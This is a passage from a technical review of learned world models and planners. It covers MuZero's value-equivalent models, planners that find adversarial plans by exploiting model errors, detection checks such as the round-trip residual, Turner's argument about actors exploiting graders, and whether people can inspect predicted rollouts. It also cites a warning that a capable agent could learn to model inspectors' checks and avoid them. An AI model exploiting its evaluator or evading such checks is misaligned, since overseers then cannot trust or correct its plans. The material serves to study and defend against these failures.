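In the block example, training through the planner can give the model the wrong θ. Suppose the planner takes only one gradient descent step, from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5. It then returns two pushes of strength θ. An expert who knows the block demonstrates two pushes of strength 1, so the loss reaches zero at θ = 1. The robot now pushes correctly and the real block reaches 1, but the model's rollout puts it at 2. The error in the model makes up for a search that stops too early. If the planner searched until the cost stopped falling, it would return pushes of 1/(2θ), and training on the same loss would give the true value of θ, 0.5.

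The newer planners in LeCun's line of work mostly avoid training the world model through the planner. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel train the model without planning, and *Traj-LeWM* uses a learned cost in only one part of the model's training.

### Right about value, wrong about the world

A model that leads to the right decisions may not need to describe the world correctly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Reinforcement learning maximises value instead of minimising cost, but the two are interchangeable with a change of sign. A model m consists of a reward function r and transition probabilities p. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator looks one step ahead:

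T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

The policy draws the action A, the model draws the next state S′, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Let T̃_π be the same operator computed with another model, m̃. The two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if and only if:

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor can reach the office by turning left through a kitchen or right through a library. Both routes take equally long, so both rooms have a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and no reward along the way, either turn gives an update of 9. A model that swaps the two rooms also gives 9 for either turn, so it is value equivalent to the true model for this v. The robot can plan a left turn with the swapped model and arrive exactly when predicted. Anyone reading the plan would expect the robot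 to pass through the library, but it would drive through the kitchen.

Now suppose somebody is asleep in the kitchen and the operator lowers that room's value to 4. The true model gives 3.6 for a left turn, but the swapped model still gives 9, so the two are no longer equivalent. A planner using the swapped model would turn left to avoid the kitchen and enter it instead. Value equivalence is always relative to the chosen policies and functions, so a model that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another.

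Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and that a rich enough set leaves only the true model. They also bound how quickly the class shrinks. With known rewards, ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities have 180 degrees of freedom. Requiring correct updates for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of them, and using ten independent functions leaves none. An agent that tracks only one task's value constrains its model far less.

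The argument for such models is that a small network lacks the capacity to represent everything in a scene. Grimm and colleagues show that fitting such a network to observed transitions can miss a model that would have given exactly the right values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a visually accurate model can still be poor for control if it misses the structure that determines reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the approach a "task-relevant misspecification". The approach suits an engineer who wants good decisions from limited memory, but someone inspecting a plan needs the information about the scene that the objective allows the network to drop.

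*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) formally links MuZero to this theory. It considers models that give the true long-run value of each policy in a set, with no separate set of functions. Under a smoothness assumption, it shows that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a loss for this property. The result concerns the behaviour policy, which collected the training data, whereas a planner needs a model to evaluate actions that this policy would not have chosen.

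### What MuZero's model learned

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the trained model has the property the theory describes. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the real environment gave.

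The error for the agent's own behaviour policy was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. None of these horizons was longer than the one used in training, which was ten steps in the two control tasks and five in Breakout. By this measure, the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

The error also depended on which actions the model evaluated. He and colleagues listed every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, then ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search is unlikely to find a good strategy if the model does not predict that it is good.

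He and colleagues tested how much planning the model could support by replacing the value network's estimates in the tree search with random rollouts inside the model. They ran the search with and without the policy network's guidance. Without guidance, search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked to some extent in Cart Pole. With guidance, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules did, and it did not beat the policy network in Breakout.

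He et al. conclude that the policy network steers the search towards actions for which the model is accurate. They speculate that MuZero's model may matter less as a simulator than as a better way of representing values and policies. They also cite earlier work in which planning at test time added little to the policy network's performance in most domains. The search tree that an inspector reads in such an agent may have had little influence on the move. The experiments cover three deterministic environments and only the plain MuZero loss, so they don't show how a model with an added observation loss would perform.

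The latent states that MuZero's model predicts can also drift away from those that its encoder computes from real observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plotted both for the same actions and found that the two paths may diverge. A latent state deep in the search can therefore lie in a region where the encoder would place no observation, and a person has no labelled examples to help interpret it.

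Guei and colleagues tried to make the latent states readable. They trained MuZero models on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. The decoder's error was part of the training loss. For Atari, they gave it a weight of 25 and added a term that aligns predicted states with encoded ones. Because these models were trained to be decodable, their reconstructed images probably make ordinary MuZero's states look more decodable than they are.

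In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions and a few predicted steps, but blurred by around 20 steps. In the Atari games, the decoded sequence stayed close to the real one when the model predicted five steps ahead, as it had in training, but diverged over longer stretches. The Breakout decoder left out the ball even when it worked from the current observation. The latent state may still contain the ball, since the agent played well and a decoder trained on pixel errors is penalized little for omitting a few pixels. But a plausible decoded image can omit the object on which the agent's next move depends.

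The search trees contained states that no game could reach. In one Gomoku tree, the model placed a stone on an occupied point, and in another branch White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The boards decoded from such states were blurry, but the predicted values stayed correct for about ten steps past the end of a game because the model carried the result forward. This is close to what value equivalence permits, where a model can predict accurate values for states that don't correspond to any possible position.

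Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. Tree search averages the values of many predicted states, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because the value errors had accumulated. Averaging can reduce the effect of errors on the chosen action, but a person who reads a single branch of the tree still sees that branch's errors in full.

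### A trajectory cost that also trains the encoder

*Traj-LeWM*, from August 2026, adds its learned trajectory cost to LeWorldModel as a network S. For each step, S takes the current state, the change to the next state, the difference from the goal and the position in time, and it averages the results. It learns from pairs in which x⁺ is an expert's run and x⁻ a worse one:

ℓ = log(1 + exp(−(S(x⁻) − S(x⁺))/β))

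With β = 0.2, as in the experiments, the loss is 0.69 when both runs have the same cost and 0.31 when the worse run costs 0.2 more. The full objective has four terms, which directly update different parts of the system:

| Term | Encoder | Predictor | Trajectory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next latent state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread of the latent states, to prevent collapse | Yes | No | No |
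| Expert runs against artificially altered ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert runs against the planner's own failures | No | No | Yes |

The predictor never receives a gradient from the trajectory cost. The preference terms compare encoded recordings rather than rollouts, so the predictor cannot satisfy them by predicting success. Training does change the encoder, which changes the space in which the predictor works. It could in principle exaggerate features that separate expert runs from bad ones and neglect other features. The small weight of 0.05 on each preference term limits this, as do the prediction and spreading terms.

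Using the trajectory cost in both training and planning raised average success over four simulated tasks from 85.8 to 93.5 per cent. *Traj-LeWM* also reports results with the planner using only the old distance to the goal, which isolates the effect of training on the encoder. Average success was then 89.0 per cent, so a little under half of the gain came from training and the rest from planning with the trajectory cost. Training alone raised success from 74 to 80 per cent at moving a cube and from 87 to 94 in the two-room task, but lowered it from 86 to 84 on the two-jointed arm. In a small trial on a real robot arm, the full system succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and LeWorldModel in 10.

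Prediction did not seem to get worse. On 1,500 recorded expert episodes per task, the new model's error over the first five predicted steps was lower in three tasks and about the same for the cube. But each model's predictions were compared with the output of its own encoder, and an encoder that discards whatever is hard to predict would also do well on this test. The result therefore doesn't show whether the latent states still describe the scene as fully as before. In the two-room task, the new encoder's attention covered the dividing wall and the doorway as well as the agent, which is some evidence that they do. The paper does not test whether a person could read more or less from the latent states.

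### What shared gradients gain and cost

Training the model on the task is easiest to justify where predicting observations wastes capacity, or where designers cannot supply a good cost function by hand. MuZero reached superhuman play with a model that did not have to reproduce board positions. The advantage is less clear for planners that aim at a goal image, because large gains are possible without changing the world model. Pham and Bera froze LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor and changed only the planning around them, and average success on the same four tasks rose from 77.5 to 94.8 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with the *Traj-LeWM* result, since the two papers measured different success rates for the original model. Pham and Bera's planner also had more help, including a network trained on expert actions to suggest starting points for the search.

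Training through the planner does make the model less legible, but in MuZero's case good play does not seem to require this. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that adding an observation-reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance about the same and made its model more faithful. Guei and colleagues varied the weight of their decoder loss in Breakout from 1 to 35. The decoded images went from mostly wrong to much better at weights of 25 and above, but the average score stayed between about 331 and 384 with no clear trend, so an engineer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to choose the readable version. In other systems such a loss can reduce performance, as DINO-WM's drop of 12 percentage points shows.

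A frozen world model avoids that conflict, because fitting a decoder to it afterwards doesn't change what the planner does. Pham and Bera trained a small decoder network on 9,000 labelled examples per task to turn LeWorldModel's latent states into numerical descriptions of the scene. They then used the decoder's output in the planning cost. The encoder and predictor didn't change, but the planner now searched for actions that made the decoded description match the goal, so the decoder's mistakes could affect the plan.

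## How planners exploit errors in the world model

Freezing the world model prevents training from making it predict false successes, but a planner can still exploit the errors that remain. A search for the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. The result can be an adversarial plan, which the model predicts will succeed but which fails when the agent executes it. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier confidently mislabels them.

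### Why more search can make a plan worse

The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus the model's error. Some plans with a low predicted cost really are good, while others only look good because of the model's error. The planner ranks plans by the prediction alone, so it can't tell them apart.

Suppose a world model predicts the exact cost of 999 in every 1,000 plans, and those costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. For the remaining plan, the model predicts a cost of 0, but the true cost is 8. A planner samples plans at random and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

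| Plans sampled | Chance of sampling a flawed plan | Average predicted cost of the chosen plan | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 63% | below 0.01 | 5.06 |
| 9,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.01 | 8.00 |

Sampling more plans helps at first, because the planner finds better ones among those the model predicts correctly. After that, extra samples mostly raise the chance of finding a plan the model overrates, and one such plan is enough to mislead the planner. The model is equally accurate in every row, so its average error on test data would not reveal the problem. The last row has as many samples as LeWorldModel's CEM planner can use for one plan.

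Real planners do not sample plans independently. When several flawed plans rank among the best in one round of CEM, the next round samples more plans like them. Gradient-based planning follows the slope of the predicted cost, even where the model's errors create that slope.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers AI systems that rely on a second learned system as a helper. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper when it is optimised for the helper's output, and that the risk also depends on how much computation is available for finding an exploit. A planner always meets the first condition, because it minimises a cost determined by the world model's predictions.

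### The gap between the model and the simulator

Agrawal and colleagues measured how far gradient-based planning drifts from reality. They defined the model-simulator gap as:

Δ = L_env − L_model

L_model is the planner's cost, the predicted distance to the goal. L_env is the same distance measured from the state the simulator reaches after executing the plan. If L_model is 0.1 and L_env is 0.9, the gap between them is 0.8.

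Using DINO-WM as the world model, they tracked both distances during planning on 50 unseen runs of PointMaze, in which a ball has to reach a point in a maze. Under gradient-based planning, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not, so the gap grew. Under CEM there was practically no gap.

The planner's action sequences can lead the model into unfamiliar states. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the predicted cost is also a rough function of the actions, with flat regions and many local minima, because training for next-state prediction does not optimize for smooth gradients. They tried a separate remedy for each problem.

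Online world modelling addresses the unfamiliar states. The planner makes a plan by gradient descent, the simulator executes it, and the actual resulting states become new training data for the world model. The method needs a simulator during training, which most real tasks do not have.

Adversarial world modelling addresses the roughness and needs only the original recordings. For each recorded transition from latent state z to z′ under action a, it finds the small changes to z and a that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model to predict z′ anyway:

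minimise over θ: E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

A single gradient step finds an approximate worst-case change to the input, with a fixed limit on the size of each change. Training on these cases makes the prediction less sensitive to tiny input changes, which removes many of the false minima. The limit is needed because a large enough change turns the state into a different scene, for which z′ is the wrong answer. In the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door into another room, success could fall sharply when the changes to the latent state were too large.

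The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 trials.

| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, after online training | Gradient-based, after adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-jointed arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

The success rates in the first column are much higher than the 28 per cent that Zhou and colleagues reported for gradient-based planning on Push-T. In these tests, the agent replanned after each step, and the cost function also included the distance of intermediate states from the goal. The difference between 98 and 92 per cent is only three of 50 trials, so the results are stronger evidence that gradient-based planning matches CEM than that it outperforms it.

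Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation alone will not make gradient-based planning work, because online training neither closed the gap nor smoothed the cost. The evidence for smoothing is good, but the case against data coverage is weaker. Online training raised success on PointMaze by 20 percentage points using 500 runs, compared with 2,000 for adversarial training. Wall is the fairer comparison because both methods used all 1,920 recorded runs, and online training made no difference there.

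### Sampling planners fail too

CEM's clean result on PointMaze suggested that sampling protects a planner from its model's errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this by executing CEM's plan in the simulator after every round of the search instead of only at the end. It used published world models without retraining them. Each plan had 25 actions, grouped into five blocks of five because the models predict one latent state per block.

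With DINO-WM on Wall, CEM's success rate over 148 problems rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after the usual 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The same pattern was milder with LeWorldModel, where success fell from a peak of 68 per cent to 64 at moving a cube and from 80 to 77 in a two-room task.

Tian and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate plans from the same round. On Wall, 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at round 10. By round 20 this had fallen to 44 per cent, so model error made up more than half of the predicted difference the planner used to choose between them.

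Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, the final plan failed 64 of the 122 problems solved in some round, a rate of 52 per cent. Some of these failures occur because different rounds solve different problems. Even the best single round solved only about 83 of the 122, so stopping there would still have missed about a third. But the losses are also systematic. In all 61 cases on Wall where the researchers could compare a problem's successful plan with the later failing one, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

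Seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner had adversarial rates between 14 and 68 per cent, and the other six had rates of 8 per cent or below. At least one of the seven used a second sampling planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages its samples, giving more weight to those with better scores.

Tian and colleagues then tested whether anything in the prediction can be used to detect an adversarial plan. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the cube task.

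The planner selected these rollouts because they end close to the goal, so the failing ones look as good as the rest. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A person who decoded one of those states into a picture would probably see an ordinary scene with the task completed.

The planned actions were slightly more useful for identifying adversarial plans. On Wall, some adversarial plans used actions larger than any in the training data, and scores based on this reached 0.61 and 0.63. Restricting the planner to actions within the training range cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. It did not change the rate on the cube task, where almost all the actions were already within range and the model mispredicted their combined effect.

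### Checking a plan against its own rollout

An adversarial image offers nothing to compare it with, but a plan comes with both its actions and the states that they are supposed to produce. Tian and colleagues use this in what they call the round-trip check. It works in four steps:

1. Before planning, they train a small network g on the recordings. Given the latent states before and after a block of five actions, g estimates the sum of those actions.
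2. During planning, the world model rolls out each candidate plan as usual.
3. For each pair of consecutive predicted states, g estimates the summed action that would connect them. The check squares the difference between this estimate and the sum in the plan, and averages over the blocks to give a residual r.
4. The planner adds the residual to the predicted cost and ranks the candidates by the total.

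Suppose a block of actions adds up to 7, but the predicted states are only as far apart as a sum of 4 would put them in the recordings. The squared difference is 9, and the plan drops down the ranking. The total cost is:

c̃ = ĉ + λr

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, and λ scales the residual to the spread of costs among the current candidates. The adversarial plan's residual only has to exceed the good plan's by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference, so the check can help even if it doesn't reliably identify adversarial plans. If the model predicts a cost of 0.1 for an adversarial plan and 0.3 for a good one, with residuals of 0.5 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4 and the planner picks the good plan.

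The network estimates the sum of the actions because two latent states five actions apart are not enough to determine the order of the actions between them. For example, moving left and then right can end in the same place as moving right and then left. In the two-room task, a network trained to recover the sum explained 96 per cent of its variation, while one trained to recover the separate actions did no better than always guessing their average. An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions. When Tian and colleagues used that target on Wall, the success rate was 64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when they used the sum.

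The next table gives adversarial rates without the check and success rates with and without it, all in per cent. The agent executes the final plan without replanning.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| LeWorldModel, two-jointed arm | CEM | 47 | 37 | 41 |
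| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
| LeWorldModel, cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| LeWorldModel, cube | CEM | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14 | 71 | 75 |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | CEM | 7 | 77 | 81 |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6 | 67 | 52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0 | 100 | 92 |

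The check helps where adversarial plans are common but tends to hurt where they are rare, so an engineer has to measure the adversarial rate before deciding whether to use it. Its gain on the two-jointed arm is small, perhaps because the effects of joint torques do not simply add up within a block. The check adds only 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on the cube task.

The largest effects come partly from a fault in the data. In the published Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because that data has the same fault. CEM's adversarial plans exploited the mismatch with oversized actions. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success without the check rose from 39 to 82 per cent, and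 its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

The 52 per cent on Wall is therefore a poor guide to planners trained on sound data, but it does show that a planner can find and use a labelling mistake that ordinary validation misses. Four of the seven high rates are on Wall, and the other three, from 16 to 47 per cent, come from LeWorldModel on different tasks.

### Reconciling the two results for CEM

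The two papers' results agree on PointMaze, the task on which both tested CEM for this failure. Agrawal and colleagues found practically no gap, and Tian and colleagues found that CEM solved all 50 problems and lost none of them. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the gap only for PointMaze, so their evidence that CEM is robust to model error may not apply to other tasks.

The published success rate for CEM on Wall is 82 per cent, about twice the 39 per cent that Tian and colleagues found for the final plan of a single search. Replanning accounts for much of the difference. When Tian and colleagues followed the published procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from where it ended up, CEM reached 88 per cent after its second plan. The round-trip check raised this only to 89 per cent. A planner can therefore produce many bad plans and still have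 a high success rate with replanning if the agent can recover from them, as it can after walking into a wall but not after dropping something fragile.

Sampling does not remove the selection effect. The damage it does depends on whether the model has errors the search can reach and on how long the search runs. Nobody has run the round-by-round test on gradient-based planning, or on a model after adversarial training, so the two planners' adversarial rates cannot be compared directly. Adversarial training probably would not repair the Wall model's labels, because it uses the recorded next states, including the wrong positions, as its targets.

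### Cutting the gradient through the states

A long rollout makes gradient-based planning harder, because the derivative for an early action passes through every later prediction. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, avoid most of this with a planner called GRASP. It treats the intermediate states as free variables, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the actions. With the last state fixed at the goal g, the basic cost is the total mismatch between each state and the model's prediction of it:

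‖F(s₀, a₀) − s₁‖² + ‖F(s₁, a₁) − s₂‖² + … + ‖F(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − g‖²

F is the world model. If every term is zero, the states form a genuine rollout that ends at the goal. The computer can evaluate all the terms in parallel.

Letting the optimiser adjust the states also gives it a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and changed them very slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step, with an action of zero. The optimiser can therefore find one of these altered states instead of useful actions.

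GRASP therefore treats each state as a constant when it serves as input to the world model. The block on a line from the earlier examples, with s′ = s + 0.5a, shows the effect. The block starts at 0, the goal is 1, both pushes are 0, and the free middle state s₁ is at 0.5. The cost is:

(0.5a₀ − s₁)² + (s₁ + 0.5a₁ − 1)²

The first term contributes 1 to the derivative with respect to s₁ and the second contributes −1. These cancel, so s₁ stays halfway between start and goal. The −1 comes from differentiating through the world model's input. GRASP drops it, leaving a derivative of 1, so gradient descent moves s₁ back towards 0, where the current pushes would actually leave the block.

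Without that gradient, the states settle on whatever the current actions produce, whether or not that leads toward the goal. GRASP adds a term that rewards every action for bringing the next predicted state closer to the goal. It also adds random noise to the states so that the search can escape bad routes, such as a straight line through a wall.

Psenka and colleagues prove that this protection has a price. No differentiable cost over states and actions can have both of these properties:

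- its minima are always trajectories that the world model could produce
- it does not depend on how the model's predictions respond to changes in the state

GRASP's main objective has the second property but not the first. To make the plans valid again, GRASP briefly runs ordinary gradient descent through the full rollout every 100 steps, changing only the actions. This brings back the state gradients, but the states are now the model's own predictions, which the optimiser cannot alter directly.

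Both parts matter in the paper's Push-T tests with 40-step plans, where the full GRASP planner succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. Success fell to 46.6 per cent when the gradient was allowed to flow through the state inputs, and to 1.6 per cent without the periods of ordinary gradient descent. CEM did slightly better than GRASP at 40 steps, with 61.4 per cent, but GRASP did better on longer plans, with 43.4 per cent against 30.2 at 50 steps and 26.2 against 7.2 at 60.

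These figures count a plan as successful if it reaches the goal inside the learned world model, so an adversarial plan would count as a success. They show that GRASP is better at minimising predicted cost over long plans, but they don't measure whether the plans would work in the simulator. The results on Wall show that success in the model and success in the simulator can differ widely.

### Turner's argument against searching for high grades

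The same selection effect underlies a broader argument about how to design advanced AI. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) consider a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for example by how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor optimizes only for the score, it will search for the highest-scoring plan, and a plan that exploits an error in the grader may score higher than any plan that makes diamonds.

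Turner and Baker say the grader can be a function that predicts the results of a sequence of actions and scores them, so the actor can exploit it without tampering with anything physical. They give the example of a search over plans that selects for errors in the model's predictions. DINO-WM's world model and cost function together fit this description of a grader.

Two hypothetical children illustrate the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing a high rating for it. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. As he gets cleverer, he notices that her ratings also rise for irrelevant reasons, such as his spending time near a gym teacher she likes, and he begins to exploit this. The other child wants to work hard and behave well, and so has no reason to look for flaws in anyone's ratings.

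Turner and Baker connect the problem to the optimiser's curse, in which the option that looks best among many tends to be one whose value has been overestimated. A known remedy is to discount very high estimates according to how uncertain they are, but Turner and Baker argue that a wide enough search will also find options whose uncertainty has been estimated wrongly. In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner gives about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

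He accepts some kinds of planning, such as thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best, because this uses a grade without making the grade the goal. He also expects the problem to be mild when there are few possible actions, and absent when the designers have listed the plans they would accept. In a third essay, he argues that an agent's values can be imperfect and still work, because they guide the search for plans instead of being its target.

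Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to the first essay. One pointed out that if searching for high-scoring plans is an effective way to build capable AI, people will do it, and somebody will have to make it safe. Turner answered that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values would still be deadly. His alternative therefore depends on giving an agent good values, which is itself an unsolved problem.

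Another commenter asked whether an agent that rules out most plans still picks the highest-scoring of the rest. People consider few plans and still persuade themselves to join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. Turner replied that the likelihood of the agent coming across a plan that fools it is what matters, and that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking would avoid lines of thought likely to produce one. CEM cannot do this, but an engineer can limit its search from outside. When Tian and colleagues stopped CEM at a round chosen using separate problems, its success rate on Wall rose from 39 to 56 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with the round-trip check.

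A third commenter argued that picking the highest-scoring option is a poor method under uncertainty because it selects for noise, and that practical systems will use softer rules that give some weight to lower-scoring options. The reply was that a soft rule makes nearly the same choice when one option scores far above the others. MPPI uses such a rule, and its adversarial rate on Wall with DINO-WM was 68 per cent, higher than CEM's.

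The experiments support Turner's account of the mechanism, since even a simple sampling planner finds its model's errors. At least at this scale, they do not support the stronger claim that search always defeats the grader. With DINO-WM on Push-T, 30 rounds of CEM lost none of the 46 problems they had solved. The size of the plan space does not explain this result on its own, because a Wall plan is also a short series of movements on a flat surface.

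Turner advises against adding more graders to protect the first. The round-trip check is a second grader, and it nearly doubled CEM's success on Wall. But the planner minimises the check's residual as part of its objective, so it also searches for plans that satisfy the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search from 30 to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent on Wall but rose from 79 to 82 per cent on the cube task.

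## Reading the predicted future

A planner computes its rollout before the agent acts, so a person could in principle check it for trouble and stop the agent in time. A 2022 forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, made this case soon after LeCun published his design, arguing that interpretation becomes much easier when an agent plans explicitly with a world model that only predicts. According to the post, once researchers understand the model's hidden states, they can see what the agent plans to do and check that no step is catastrophic before the agent acts.

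The author thought researchers could learn to read those states with methods they already used to trace small computations inside neural networks. The author also warned that a powerful enough agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them, and that thorough checking would require more resources as agents became more capable.

The post's main caveat was that if designers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn an implicit policy. Part of the decision would then happen inside a module that is supposed only to predict, and the rollout would no longer fully explain the agent's behavior. When a commenter objected that LeCun never proposes training everything together, the author corrected the post but still expected some joint training, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules.

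Another commenter objected that the world model is still a mass of vectors produced by gradient descent, as hard to interpret as any other network, and that nobody may understand what the cost means in the model's own terms. The author replied that a planner at least provides a causal explanation for each action: the agent chose it because the model predicted that it would lead to a particular low-cost state. Decoding that state might be hard, but working out what an agent is trying to do from the activations of a policy network would be much harder. A third commenter agreed that interpretation looked even harder in the alternatives, but still thought it looked extraordinarily hard in LeCun's design.

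Systems such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel largely avoid the problem of joint training because their world models learn only from prediction. For these systems, the argument depends on whether people can read the latent states.

### Probes, decoders and stored examples

A probe is a small network that reads one property from a latent state, such as the position of a block. Researchers collect latent states for which they know the property's value, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. They need to compare its error with that of a constant guess, because a probe can look accurate if the block is usually in the same place. A low error shows that the latent state contains the information in a form the probe can recover, but not that the planner's cost function depends on it. A high error suggests that the information is missing but doesn't prove it, since a larger probe might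 recover it. Researchers also have to choose the property in advance, so a probe for the block's position won't detect a person entering the scene.

The image that a decoder makes from a latent state can reveal things nobody thought to probe for. But the decoder produces a complete image even if the latent state lacks some of the information. Suppose a door is open in nine out of ten training images and the encoder discards the state of the door. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will make each pixel of the door a weighted average, nine parts open and one part closed. The inspector will see a slightly blurred open door even when the door is closed. A decoder trained to make sharp, realistic images might produce a clear open door instead.

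The third method searches a store of recorded images for those whose latent states are closest to the predicted one. These images contain no invented detail, but they can only show situations that have already been recorded. If a plan would cause a new kind of accident, the search returns the most similar recorded scene. It also can't distinguish scenes that the encoder maps to the same point. A large distance to the nearest example is a useful warning, but a small distance gives little reassurance, because failing plans can end in predicted states that look ordinary.

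Stored examples also help people inspect goals that have no image. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn instructions, such as pushing a red object halfway to a green zone, into goal latents. In two of three training runs, the output was closest to the latent state of the intended stage for 94 to 100 per cent of the pushing queries. In the other run, the figure was 76 to 100 per cent, depending on the kind of query. The planner in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also predicts its subgoals only as latent states, partly to avoid the computation needed to generate images. To see what these subgoals represent, a person has to decode them or look up similar images.

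### Pictures of a plan

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to inspect plans made with LeWorldModel. LePlanner replaces CEM's long search with a network that proposes a plan, receives the world model's rollout and corrects the plan, three times in all. The decoders are not used in planning, so their mistakes cannot affect the agent's actions.

In the two-room task, the decoded images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 54.8 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, and this value corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 per cent of the full brightness range. The decoder's squared error was 324 times smaller than the error from always showing the average frame. On Push-T, it was 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames. The Push-T images were clear enough to locate the block and the pusher, but their blur was not a measure of the world model's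 quality. A decoder with a high score can still omit an object as small as the ball missing from MuZero's decoded Breakout images.

To separate the decoder's errors from the world model's, Bansal and colleagues compared three pictures for each step of a plan:

- the actual frame from the environment
- the re-encoded frame, which the decoder makes from the latent state of the actual frame
- the imagined frame, which the decoder makes from the predicted latent state

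They attribute any difference between the actual and re-encoded frames to the decoder, and any further difference in the imagined frame to the world model. The comparison isolates the world model's errors, as far as the decoder can display them. But the encoder can also cause the first difference, because no decoder can restore a detail the encoder has discarded.

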